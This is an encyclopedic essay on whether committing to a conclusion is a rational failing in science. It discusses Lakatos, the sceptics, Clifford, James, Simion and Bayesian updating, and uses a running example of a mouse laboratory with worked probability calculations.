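# Whether committing to a conclusion is a rational failing in scientific inquiry

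## What it means to commit to a conclusion

In the philosophy of science, to commit to a conclusion is to settle on one answer to a question instead of continuing to weigh several. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational scientist should ever do this. Some hold that evidence only raises or lowers a theory's probability, so a good inquirer tracks the probabilities and leaves every question open. Others think that scientists need beliefs and settled questions to make progress, and that science as a whole may even need some stubborn people. The dispute belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and partly to the study of how research communities work.

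### Lakatos's charge

Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk for the Open University, called blind commitment to a theory "an intellectual crime". He was attacking the idea that a statement counts as knowledge if enough people believe it strongly enough. He pointed out that many people have had total faith in absurd tales about demons and angels, while Newton never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance, although he had produced the most powerful theory in science. Lakatos concluded that a theory's scientific value depends on its support in facts, however strongly people believe it, and that the mark of scientific behaviour is "a certain scepticism even towards one's most cherished theories".

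The word "blind" matters because Lakatos did not object to all commitment. Later in the same talk he observed that scientists do not drop a theory merely because facts contradict it, and he did not blame them for this. He also thought it "not dishonest" for a scientist to stay with a research programme (a series of theories built around a fixed core) that has stopped predicting anything new, though he thought honesty required keeping the record public.

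Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, had attributed a harsher view to Karl Popper, the philosopher who put refutation at the centre of scientific method. He wrote that for Popper, belief is a biological weakness that criticism must keep under control, but commitment is "an outright crime". This version condemns commitment without the qualifier "blind". The wording is Lakatos's, and it fits awkwardly with a footnote in the same paper that quotes Popper as finding considerable value in "sticking to a theory as long as possible". Lakatos contrasted Popper with Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of scientific revolutions, for whom (in Lakatos's telling) progress begins when scientists pass from criticism to commitment.

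The participants in this debate may not all have meant the same thing by "commit". In *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates on Scientific Change?*, Barseghyan and Shaw (2017) complain that historians and philosophers use "accept", "commit", "pursue" and "embrace" at crucial points in their arguments without defining them. They argue that Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, a critic of all fixed rules of method, talked past each other for this reason. The two disagreed about when scientists may abandon a theory, but Lakatos was concerned with accepting it as the best account available, and Feyerabend mainly with working on it.

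### One laboratory, two explanations

Suppose a laboratory adds a drug to the food of some mice, and these mice live longer than the others. One explanation is that the drug slows ageing. Another is that the drug tastes bad, so the mice eat less, and eating less accounts for the whole effect. A second laboratory is now testing this by giving undrugged mice the same small rations and measuring how long they live.

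Marta believes the drug explanation. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. Believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true and to treat it as settled when reasoning about other things, and Marta does both.

Joost, who runs the laboratory, prefers numbers. He puts the drug explanation at 0.9, the appetite explanation at 0.08, and everything else, such as a mix-up of cages, at 0.02. These are credences, degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and they add up to 1 because exactly one of the three possibilities must be true. Certainty that a claim is true is a credence of 1, and certainty that it is false is a credence of 0. Marta is not certain of the drug explanation, but she can still believe it in the everyday sense. Some philosophers, however, equate belief with credence 1, and Mandelbaum and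 Ballarini describe the relation between belief and credence as a long-running debate.

Nkechi takes the drug explanation as a premise when she plans the next experiment, because her dose calculations make sense only if the drug itself causes the effect. Yet she thinks the appetite explanation is more likely. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this attitude acceptance, a policy of including a claim among one's premises in a particular context, "whether or not one feels it to be true". He held that acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary. *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (Jones 2003) illustrates acceptance with a lawyer who proceeds as if her client were innocent while believing that he is not.

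Other writers use "acceptance" to mean more than Cohen does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory includes believing that it is right about everything observable and committing to keep working within it. For Barseghyan and Shaw, a community accepts a theory when it regards the theory as the best available description of its subject. Cohen's sense is the useful one for the laboratory because it allows Nkechi to accept a premise that conflicts with her belief.

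Tom spends his days working on the drug explanation, making variants of the molecule and looking for a mechanism, though his credence in it is only 0.3. He is pursuing the explanation, which means he puts time into developing and testing it, whatever he believes about it. Barseghyan and Shaw give the example of string theory, which many physicists think is worth developalthough the physics community does not accept any version of it. They also cite James Clerk Maxwell, who worked on his kinetic theory without accepting it. Pursuit also differs from Nkechi's acceptance. She takes the drug explanation for granted so that she can work on something else, while Tom is trying to find out how much merit it has.

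### Suspending judgement

Ruth has read all the data, thinks that they do not decide the matter, and suspends judgement. The laboratory's accountant, who has never heard of the mice, also takes neither side, but it would be odd to call him undecided. Friedman (2013) makes the same point in *Suspended Judgment* with cavemen, who had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson but had not suspended judgement about it.

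Friedman shows that suspending judgement on a question takes more than considering it and believing neither answer. She imagines a reader who begins to consider a question but forgets it when the plumber arrives to fix his shower. He meets both conditions, yet he has only stopped thinking about the question. To suspend judgement, he would have to take up a neutral stance. Philosophers disagree about what this stance is. Raleigh (2021), in *Suspending is Believing*, takes it to involve a belief that one cannot yet tell which answer is true, whereas Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, likens it to curiosity.

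Ruth could lean towards the drug explanation, with a credence of 0.7 say, and still not have made up her mind. Her stance is therefore not the same as a credence of one half, though she may happen to have that credence. Raleigh adds the case of a lottery ticket owner who knows that the ticket will very probably lose, but can quite reasonably suspend judgement on whether it is the winner. He also mentions people who suspend judgement without assigning any probability.

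Raleigh takes from Friedman a further argument that suspending judgement is not the same as having a credence near one half. Suppose Ruth suspends judgement on ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, with a credence of one half in "yes" for each. Her credence that all ten answers are "yes" should then be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, and her credence that at least one is "yes" should be 1023/1024. If suspending meant having a credence near one half, she could not suspend judgement about either of these combined claims, though she has learned nothing new about any of the ten questions. This is persuasive only if one shares the intuition that she may stay undecided about something she considers a thousand-to-one shot, and one could reply that she simply disbelieves it. But suspension is not limited to credences near one half even on a view that Friedman opposes, which holds that belief is credence 1, disbelief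 is credence 0, and suspension is any precise credence in between. Andrew del Rio's *Absence of Evidence Against Belief as Credence 1* answers one of her arguments against that view.

### Four senses of commitment

Jones distinguishes commitment to a theory's truth from commitment to behaving in accordance with it. Assessing the charge of irrationality requires a finer division, because people who accuse a scientist of being "committed" may mean that she is certain, that she has closed the question, that she resists contrary evidence, or that she works for the theory or defends it. A scientist can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the other three.

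Suppose Marta becomes certain of the drug explanation, so that her credence in it is 1. She still follows the second laboratory's interim reports and checks its figures, so she has not closed the question. Friedman sees a kind of incoherence in wondering about something when one knows the answer, but people do it. Marta does not argue for the drug explanation, because she has moved to a project on sleep. If the test goes against the explanation, she will give it up the same day. A strict follower of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences on new evidence, could not do so, because under the rule a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever happens. Certainty therefore makes an ideal Bayesian resistant to contrary evidence, though real people lose certainties fairly often.

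Joost has closed the question. He has given the cages to another project and stopped reading about the subject. His credence in the drug explanation is still 0.9, so he accepts that he could be wrong. He does not campaign for that explanation, and when a visitor shows him contrary data, he lowers his credence and reopens the question.

The second laboratory now reports that undrugged mice on small rations live just as long as the drugged ones. Suppose this result is nine times as probable if the appetite explanation is true as if the drug explanation is true. Leaving other possibilities aside, someone who began with even credences should move to 0.9 for the appetite explanation. Ruth began with even credences but stays at one half. She is resisting the evidence even though she is certain of nothing, regards the question as open and works for neither side, so a person can resist evidence without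 having a favourite theory.

Tom lowers his credence as he should, keeps the question open, and goes on working on the drug explanation. Defending a theory is somewhat different from this. If conference organisers ask Nkechi to make the case for the drug, she will gather and present evidence for a conclusion she started with, which is advocacy. Tom's experiments might refute the theory he works on, and he would report it if they did. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement*, goes further and proposes that researchers who champion their own theories have an attitude towards them, endorsement, that is distinct from belief.

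Jones argues that scientists who favour a theory generally also believe it. His main evidence comes from the sociologists Gerald Gilbert and Michael Mulkay's analysis of interviews with biochemists who were in the middle of a 1970s dispute about how cells store energy. The biochemists attributed their own views to experiments, and their opponents' views to dogmatism, strong personalities or being too invested in a theory. Jones takes this as a sign that they believed their own theories, because people cannot comfortably go on believing a claim while thinking they hold it for reasons unrelated to its truth. A lawyer can defend a claim she does not believe without this discomfort, because she can say that defending the client is her job.

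This is only suggestive, because a scientist who merely accepted a theory would also have professional reasons to cite experiments in its favour. Jones replies that people argue the same way in all theoretical discussion, but a social norm could be just as widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia article also cites contrary evidence from a 2020 survey by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén, who found that working scientists' attitudes were largely in line with van Fraassen's account, on which accepting a theory does not require believing it true.

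### What a rational failing is

A rational failing is a fault in how a person responds to her evidence or pursues her aims. It is different from being wrong. If someone swapped the labels on the cages and Marta had no way of knowing, she could reason without error from the records to a false conclusion. A student who favours the drug explanation because he likes the manufacturer's logo has reasoned badly even if he turns out to be right.

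Evidence and aims play different parts in different attitudes. Raleigh imagines an evil demon who offers a lavish reward for suspending judgement. The reward would give a person a practical reason to suspend, but it would have no bearing on whether her evidence warranted it. Rewards do bear on which explanation to pursue. Suppose success with the drug explanation would be worth 100 units to Tom, and success with the appetite explanation 20. If his credences are 0.3 and 0.7, and the work is equally likely to succeed whichever explanation is true, the drug project has an expected value of 30 and the appetite project 14. His low credence in the drug explanation is therefore not enough to show that he was wrong to pursue it, though different stakes or a change in the resources the work requires could make it a bad choice.

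A rational failing also differs from doing harm to the group. Five laboratories might each judge the drug explanation more likely and sensibly work on it, leaving the alternative untested. A sixth laboratory, whose head ignores the evidence out of vanity, might test it. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, argue more generally that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals a rational one. In their model, scientists in a network repeatedly choose among lines of research with uncertain payoffs, and each sees her neighbours' results as well as her own. The theorems compare how a method performs for a scientist working alone with how it performs for a community.

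The answer depends on what counts as performing well, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues stress that some versions of the independence thesis are true and others false. They conclude that dogmatic adherence to a theory can hold science back in some settings and provide useful diversity in others. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) grant that individual and group rationality are independent in theory, but they distrust accounts of real cases in which irrational members supposedly produced a rational group. For example, they argue that information cascades, in which people copy the choices of those who went before them, are better understood as a form of cooperation.

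## The case for withholding judgement, and the cost of missing truths

The idea that committing to a conclusion is a fault is much older than Popper and Lakatos. Ancient sceptics held a version of it, René Descartes held another in the seventeenth century, and the mathematician William Clifford gave it its best-known form in 1877. These versions differ considerably in how much they forbid. The philosopher and psychologist William James answered Clifford in 1896 by pointing out that people who guard against error also miss truths, and some philosophers now argue that withholding judgement can be a rational failing.

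### Sextus Empiricus and the balance of arguments

Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, wrote the fullest surviving account of Pyrrhonism, a school of scepticism named after Pyrrho. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, Pyrrhonians question whether belief is rational, whereas modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible.

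Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (translated into English by Benson Mates in 1996), sorts philosophers by how their search for truth has gone. The Dogmatists think they have found it, certain members of Plato's Academy hold that nobody can, and the Sceptics are still looking. A Sceptic is good at setting against any argument another that seems just as convincing. If someone infers divine providence from the order of the heavens, the Sceptic points out that good people often fare badly and bad people well. Once neither side seems more credible, a condition Sextus calls equipollence, he neither affirms nor denies, and he finds to his surprise that peace of mind follows. As an argument against commitment, this comes to:

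1. For every claim about something that is not evident, there is an incompatible claim that is equally credible.
2. It is rash to assent to one of two incompatible claims that are equally credible.
3. So it is rash to assent to any claim about something that is not evident.

The conclusion applies to most of science. Sextus would not dispute that the drugged mice appear to have lived longer, but he would suspend judgement on theories such as the claim that the drug slows ageing.

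The case for withholding judgement rests mainly on premise 1, which is hard to believe of every question. Sextus mostly supports it by producing a counter-argument each time. When he cannot answer an argument, he replies that it was sound before anyone had thought of it, so a sound argument for the opposite may also exist undiscovered. This makes a counter-argument possible, but gives no reason to think that one is likely or that it would be as strong. An undiscovered argument could equally well favour the claim. Joost's credence of 0.9 in the drug explanation already leaves some room for surprises.

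Sextus can reply that he never asserted the premises and is only reporting how things appear to him. He also warns that his own arguments may be unsound. This makes him hard to refute, but it weakens his complaint about the "precipitancy of the Dogmatists" ("rashness" in other translations). If the evidence about the mice seems lopsided to Marta, learning that it seems balanced to Sextus gives her little reason to drop her belief.

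He has a better answer to the objection that a person without beliefs could not act. He explains that sceptics follow appearances by eating when hungry, keeping the customs of their country and practising the crafts they have learned. Someone could perhaps run a mouse laboratory this way. Interpreters disagree about whether Pyrrhonian sceptics give up all beliefs or only theoretical ones.

### Descartes on assenting too far

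Descartes withheld judgement for a different purpose, to reach certainty. In the Fourth Meditation (1641) he asks how he can make mistakes if a God who is no deceiver gave him his faculties. His answer is that he misuses them, and it yields a rule:

1. A judgement involves the intellect, which presents an idea, and the will, which affirms or denies it.
2. The will reaches further than the intellect, so a person can affirm things that she does not clearly and distinctly perceive.
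3. If she does so, she either affirms something false or hits on the truth by luck, and both are misuses of the will.
4. So she should withhold judgement on anything she does not clearly and distinctly perceive.

Descartes thinks that anyone who keeps to this rule cannot err, because God is the source of every clear and distinct perception.

The argument depends mostly on the second half of premise 3. This is plausible when there is nothing to choose between two answers, as in Descartes's own example of whether his mind and body are the same thing. But he extends the rule to cases in which probable guesses pull him one way, because he thinks that knowing they are only guesses is enough to push his assent the other way. If Joost believes the drug explanation on strong but inconclusive evidence, and it is true, he is not right by luck in the way he would be if he had tossed a coin. Descartes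 has only two categories, clear perception and everything else, and claims about mice would seldom count as clear perception, so his rule, taken literally, would leave researchers in the laboratory with almost no beliefs about their subject.

### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford (1877), in *The Ethics of Belief*, described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about her seaworthiness, and an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of the doubts by thinking of her many safe voyages and trusting in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thinks the owner would be just as guilty even if the ship had arrived safely, because his fault lies in how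 he came by the belief.

From this case, and a similar one about people who spread accusations without checking them, Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The route there is roughly:

1. Every belief affects what the believer does and how she inquires, and helps to form the common stock of beliefs on which other people rely.
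2. So anyone who believes on insufficient evidence puts others at risk. Even if the belief is true, she becomes more credulous, and so do the people around her.
3. It is wrong to do this to others, however small the belief.
4. So it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence.

The story of the ship is convincing partly because lives depend on the belief. Clifford's "always" requires premise 2 to hold for trivial beliefs too. He offers no evidence that someone who believes on thin grounds that her neighbour's cat is twelve years old becomes more gullible about ships. Even if she did, a useful truth might be worth a tiny harm.

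Clifford also considers an owner who is certain that the ship is sound but has it inspected anyway. He agrees that the inspection would be right but doubts that it would be enough, because someone who holds a strong belief on a question, or even wants to hold one, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. This would apply to Marta when she checks the second laboratory's figures. It is also a problem for Clifford's own view, because he insists that nobody may inquire into a doctrine once and then treat it as settled. People who have earned their beliefs must therefore keep testing them, with the bias he describes.

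Clifford thought that sufficient evidence could justify belief, though he never said how much was sufficient. He thought that some principles had earned a "practical certainty" by surviving careful tests, and he accepted that there is hydrogen in the sun because sunlight shows the same spectral lines as hydrogen on earth. He also thought people could believe a witness if they had reasonable grounds to think him informed and truthful. When the evidence does not yet justify belief, he thought people in many cases had a duty to act on probabilities, because acting is how they get more evidence. Clifford could therefore approve of Tom, who works on the drug explanation without believing it, but would object to Joost, who has stopped looking.

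### James on the two commandments

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James replied to Clifford by separating two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, which he called "two separable laws". A person who believes nothing avoids all error but gains no truth. James thought Clifford had put avoiding error first without any evidence that required it. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so as not to risk a wound.

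James thinks that a person who suspends judgement also takes a risk, that of missing a truth, and that our "passional nature" (roughly, our hopes, fears and inclinations) may sometimes decide between this risk and that of believing a falsehood. He allows this only when the intellect cannot settle the matter and the person faces a genuine option, meaning a choice between two hypotheses that is living, forced and momentous. The choice is living if both hypotheses have some real appeal to her, forced if she cannot avoid choosing, as when she must either accept a truth or go without it, and momentous if the opportunity is unique and the stakes are high. James's main example is religious faith. He adds cases in which belief helps to bring about its own truth, such as trusting that a new acquaintance likes you, which makes it likelier that he will.

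James thought that scientific questions almost never meet these conditions. A scientist can usually wait, so "sceptical balance" is wise if she wants to avoid mistakes. He made an exception for discovery. He thought science would be far less advanced without people who passionately wanted their own ideas confirmed, and that the best investigator combines an eager interest in one side with an equal fear of being deceived. So his view does not permit Marta to believe the drug explanation ahead of the evidence, though it allows her to hope it is true.

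Some of the disagreement with Clifford is about what belief is. James measures how live a hypothesis is to someone by her willingness to act on it, and for practical purposes he counts a willingness to act irrevocably as belief. A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis therefore "believes in it to that extent". Clifford would say that the chemist is acting on a probability, and would not object. In this report's terms the chemist is pursuing the hypothesis, and people who merely pursue or accept a claim can get many of the benefits that James expects from belief. James's best cases are those in which believing something helps make it true, as with the acquaintance, but Marta's trust that her mice will live longer does not lengthen their lives.

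### How probable is probable enough?

Neither man put numbers on the two aims, but it is easy to do so. Let a true belief be worth R and let a false one cost W, with both positive, and let suspending judgement score 0. If a claim has probability p, the expected score for believing it is

pR − (1 − p)W.

Believing beats suspending when this is greater than 0, that is, when pR > (1 − p)W. Adding pW to both sides gives p(R + W) > W, and so

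p > W / (R + W).

With R = 1 and W = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Joost's credence in the drug explanation is 0.9, so his expected score for believing it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and he does better to believe. Ruth's credence is 0.7, so her expected score for believing it is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and she does better to suspend. By the same reasoning, believing that the claim is false beats suspending when p is below 0.2. Suspending is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

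| Cost of a false belief, W (with R = 1) | Believe the claim if p is above | Suspending is best if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (no such range) |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.99 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to R. If W is less than R, the threshold falls below one half, and following the rule can mean believing both a claim and its denial. With R = 1, W = 1/4 and p = 0.5, for example, each belief has an expected score of 0.375, but a person cannot rationally hold both. So either W must be at least as large as R, or some further rule has to choose between the two beliefs.

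If Sextus is right that the arguments always balance, p is always one half, and suspending judgement is better whenever error is even slightly worse than truth is good. He needs only premise 1, not a great fear of error. Descartes needs W to be unlimited, because for any finite W, some probability short of 1 exceeds the threshold. Clifford's "sufficient evidence" could mean a probability above the threshold, in which case he and James disagree about W and R and might agree about everything else. His ship example is so persuasive because W includes several hundred deaths, which puts the threshold very close to 1. This doesn't show that the threshold is high for beliefs that would do little harm if false.

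James's momentous options are those with a large R. If W stays at 4 and R rises to 36, the threshold drops to 0.1. This brings him uncomfortably close to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. By the same reasoning, a large enough reward would justify believing almost anything. James's defence is that the hypothesis must first be live for the person, and that Pascal's reasoning does not move people for whom it is not. But what is live for someone depends largely on her upbringing, as he admits, so this requirement protects her from odd beliefs only if she was brought up not to find them tempting.

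The formula takes p, R and W as given, and p must be the probability that the evidence supports. Otherwise the shipowner could justify himself by entering the confidence he had talked himself into. The formula also deals with one claim at a time, and applying any threshold below 1 to many claims together leads to the lottery and preface paradoxes.

It is harder to settle whether anyone is entitled to tell a person what her R and W should be. Chakravartty (2015), in *Suspension of Belief and Epistemologies of Science*, reads James as holding that the risks people take with belief reflect their temperament, and that no one degree of risk is required of everybody. He uses a similar idea to interpret the dispute between scientific realists, who believe that there are electrons with negative charge, and empiricists such as van Fraassen, who suspend judgement about everything unobservable and so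 neither affirm nor deny this. Chakravartty argues that the two sides have the same data and reason equally well, but can rationally draw the line between belief and suspension in different places.

This seems reasonable for electrons, where both sides make the same predictions, but it is harder to accept elsewhere. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.999 can still justify suspending judgement by setting W at 1,000 times R. If W is only a matter of temperament, she can be criticised only for being cautious.

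### When withholding is the fault

Mona Simion thinks that someone who withholds judgement can be doing something wrong. In *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), she presents her project as the counterpart of Clifford's. He asked whether it is always wrong to believe without enough evidence, and she asks whether it is always wrong not to believe when one has enough and nothing undermines it. One of her examples is Neda, who suspends judgement whenever reliable experts report that vaccines are safe or that humans are changing the climate, because "scientists sometimes get it wrong". Another is a detective who finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the weapon and his written confession, but cannot bring himself to believe that the butler, who is his friend, did it.

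Neda's remark about scientists is true, and it resembles Sextus's point about arguments that nobody has found yet. But in *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe*, Simion objects that Neda fails to take up evidence that is easily available to her. On Simion's account, evidence consists of facts that a person is in a position to know and that make a claim more probable. Our cognitive capacities need to take in such facts to fulfil their function of producing knowledge, much as lungs need to take in oxygen. Simion therefore describes a failure to take in easily available evidence as a malfunction.

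Simion (2024) argues in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* that evidence justifies suspending belief in a claim if it is too weak to justify believing the claim. It justifies complete neutrality only if it is equally strong on both sides. So Ruth at 0.7 may suspend belief, but she ought still to lean towards the drug explanation. Simion adds that a person can have the right evidence for suspending and still suspend badly, for example out of wishful thinking. Such a person resembles Clifford's shipowner whose ship arrives safely, since both hold an attitude that might have been fine if they had reached it properly.

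In her chapter *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* (2024), Simion also applies her account to sceptics, mainly modern sceptics about knowledge, and concludes that their suspension of judgement is impermissible. They nevertheless seem reasonable, she argues, because they meet a "contrary-to-duty" obligation, which applies to someone who has already broken another duty. For example, a person who breaks a promise ought at least to apologise.

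One objection to a duty to believe whatever the evidence supports is that it would be endless. Simion discusses a case of Friedman's in which someone counting the windows of the Chrysler Building ignores everything else happening in the street. Simion answers that people can take in only so much at once. While counting, the person is not in a position to know about the man in the green hat leaving the station, and so has no duty to form a belief about him.

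Flores's largely admiring review, *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, raises more basic objections to Simion's view. Flores asks why we should think that the function of cognition is to produce knowledge, rather than knowledge where it is useful and comforting illusions elsewhere. Some psychologists and philosophers have proposed something similar. Flores thinks Simion could reply that only some of our capacities have the function of producing knowledge, and that other parts of the mind can mask them. Flores also doubts that a biological function implies anything about what a person ought to do. The function of a uterus is to nourish a fetus, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to become pregnant. Flores would rather ground the duty in our need to rely on one another for information, which is close to Clifford's view.

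Her last objection is that people often resist evidence after taking it in. Someone who dislikes a study's result may read the study closely, take in the evidence properly, and then come up with good alternative explanations. Such cases are hard to judge. In the mouse laboratory, the appetite explanation was the sort an opponent of the drug would think of, but it was also worth testing.

The objection about function matters most for the problem of R and W. If Simion is right, the function of our cognitive capacities determines when evidence is sufficient, and Neda cannot excuse herself by setting W very high. If Simion is wrong about the function, we need another reason to think Neda's caution is a fault rather than a preference. One reason might be that her suspension of judgement harms other people, as the shipowner's belief did.

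### Putting off a judgement and being unsure

Simion's rule that you should not suspend judgement when your evidence is enough for a justified belief looks too strict in some everyday cases. In one that McGrath's *Being Neutral* borrows from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, you have some suspicious spots on your skin. Earlier ones were harmless, so you have good reason to think these are too, but your doctor has ordered a test that will settle the matter in a few days. It seems sensible to suspend judgement until then. McGrath thinks this can be sensible even if a belief formed today would be true, justified and a case of knowledge, because a belief formed after the test is more likely to be all three.

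McGrath's explanation is that people use "suspending judgement" to mean several different things. One is agnosticism, which is having a degree of confidence too low for belief and too high for disbelief. Only the evidence and one's grasp of it bear on whether agnosticism is justified, so a test due on Friday is no reason to be less confident today. Another is suspending judgement in his stricter sense, which is putting off making up one's mind because one aims to do it later, or once certain conditions hold. A coming test is an excellent reason to do that. A third is inquiring, or aiming to find out the answer.

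A person can be agnostic without putting off judgement, or put off judgement without being agnostic. Suppose an official is about to destroy the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered the torture of a prisoner, and the document makes it about 50 per cent likely that the leader did. You should be agnostic, but there is no point in putting off your judgement, since you will never be better placed to make it. A juror who follows the judge's instruction to put the defendant's guilt out of her mind until the end of the trial has put off judging, and may have no degree of confidence about it. A person may also put off judging a question she has taken off her research agenda, in case better evidence turns up one day.

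McGrath answers two objections to his account of suspending judgement. The first is that it wrongly counts a dinner guest as refraining from judgement about whether the food is bland when he knows that it is and keeps the thought out of his mind to enjoy the evening. McGrath responds by limiting the account to judgements that form a new belief, which excludes the guest because he already believes the food is bland. This change is made to fit the case, but it is fairly natural. The second objection is that if we can omit judgements at will, we can presumably also believe at will, which few philosophers accept. Following Robert Audi, McGrath replies that a person may be able to suppress a sneeze at will without being able to sneeze at will. Descartes could also use this reply, since his rule asks us only to hold back from judging.

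A more serious difficulty is that McGrath's account makes it hard to say when suspending judgement is a rational failing, a problem he leaves open. If suspending is something we do, an offer of $1,000 to suspend looks like a good reason to do it. Raleigh's demon also offered a reward, but Raleigh held that the reward had no bearing on whether the evidence warranted suspending. McGrath suggests that epistemologists might assess suspension by its expected epistemic value, and the scores for R and W are a simple way to try this.

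Suppose the second laboratory's result will settle the question about the mice in a month, and Marta's attitude is scored once for that month and once for the time afterwards, with R = 1 and W = 4. If she gives the drug explanation a probability of 0.9 and believes it now, her expected score for the month is 0.5, compared with 0 if she waits. As long as she will read the result correctly either way, she does better to believe now and change her mind if necessary, so the coming test is not by itself a reason to wait. But if Clifford is right, her belief makes her more likely to misread the result. Each misreading turns a later score of 1 into −4, a loss of 5. If believing now raises the chance of misreading by more than 0.1, the expected loss is greater than the 0.5 she gains, and she should wait. If the later period counts ten times as much, because she will hold her final view for years,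 she should wait if the increase is more than 0.01.

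## Certainty and Bayesian updating

Marta can believe the drug explanation without being certain of it. Many Bayesians, who hold that rational people revise their credences by Bayes' rule, think she should never be certain of it or of any other scientific claim. Their main argument is that once a credence reaches 1, updating by the rule can't lower it, whatever evidence comes in later.

### Three results against the drug

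Let D be the drug explanation, A the appetite explanation and E a new result. P(D | E) is the credence in D that a person should have once she learns E. Bayes' rule is

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E).

The same formula holds for A. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(D | E) / P(A | E) = [P(D) / P(A)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | A)].

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each explanation made the result.

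Suppose A and D are the only possible explanations, and the second laboratory runs its small-rations experiment three times. Each result is ten times as probable if A is true as if D is, and the results are independent given either explanation. A person with a credence of 0.99 in D starts with odds of 99 to 1. The first result cuts the odds to 9.9 to 1, a credence of 9.9/10.9, or about 0.91. The second cuts them to 0.99 to 1, a credence of about 0.50, and the third to 0.099 to 1, a credence of about 0.09.

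| Starting credence in the drug explanation | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row never changes because a person who is certain of D gives A a credence of 0, and multiplying 0 by a likelihood ratio leaves 0. If she observes something that D makes impossible, however, the formula becomes 0/0 and her new credence is undefined.

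Logarithms make the pattern easier to see. The base-10 logarithm of 99 is about 2, and each result subtracts 1 from it. Certainty corresponds to infinite log odds, which stay infinite no matter how many times you subtract 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, a page on a mathematics reference site, adds that a person who starts with finite odds would need infinitely strong evidence to become certain.

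According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, the statistician Dennis Lindley's rule is that nobody should give an event a probability of 1 unless logic can show it to be true, or 0 unless logic can show it to be false. Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley also called zero probabilities "in a sense, unreasonable".

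This is a good argument against a credence of exactly 1, but it does little to prevent stubbornness. Someone who starts with odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 obeys Cromwell's rule, yet she would need a hundred of these results to reach even odds, and no laboratory will repeat an experiment that many times to persuade her.

### Regularity and the endless run of heads

The general principle, which philosophers call regularity, permits a credence of 0 only for logical falsehoods and 1 only for logical truths. Its defenders also appeal to betting. If Marta's credence in D is 1, she should think it fair to pay one euro for a ticket that returns one euro only if D is true. She cannot gain from this bet, and she loses a euro if D is false. The argument is convincing to anyone who already grants that D might be false, but Marta will reply that she sees no way of losing.

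Infinite cases cause more trouble. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ. An endless run of heads cannot be more probable than any of these, so its probability is smaller than every positive real number and is therefore 0. But an endless run of heads is possible, as is every other endless sequence.

No choice of real-valued credences can satisfy regularity here, as Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues note in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018). At most n mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/n or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. All the outcomes with positive probability can therefore be listed, from most to least probable. No list can contain every infinite sequence of heads and tails, so some of these sequences must have probability 0.

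Defenders of regularity respond by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) develops a theory in which every endless sequence of fair tosses has the same infinitesimal probability, 1 divided by an infinite number that measures how many sequences there are.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not save regularity. Suppose a fair coin is tossed endlessly. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so x = y/2. But the tosses from the second onwards are also an endless sequence of fair tosses, so Williamson thought that y must equal x. It follows that x = x/2, so x must be 0, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

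The replies deny that y equals x. *Non-Archimedean Probability* follows the philosopher Ruth Weintraub, who observed that Williamson has to relabel the tosses, which the theory does not allow. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, denies that the two events have the same structure. Exactly one sequence has heads on every toss, but two have heads on every toss from the second onwards, because the first toss can land either way, so y should be 2x. In an earlier paper, *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson concluded that a principle about shifting the starting point of a series of tosses fails and that regularity survives.

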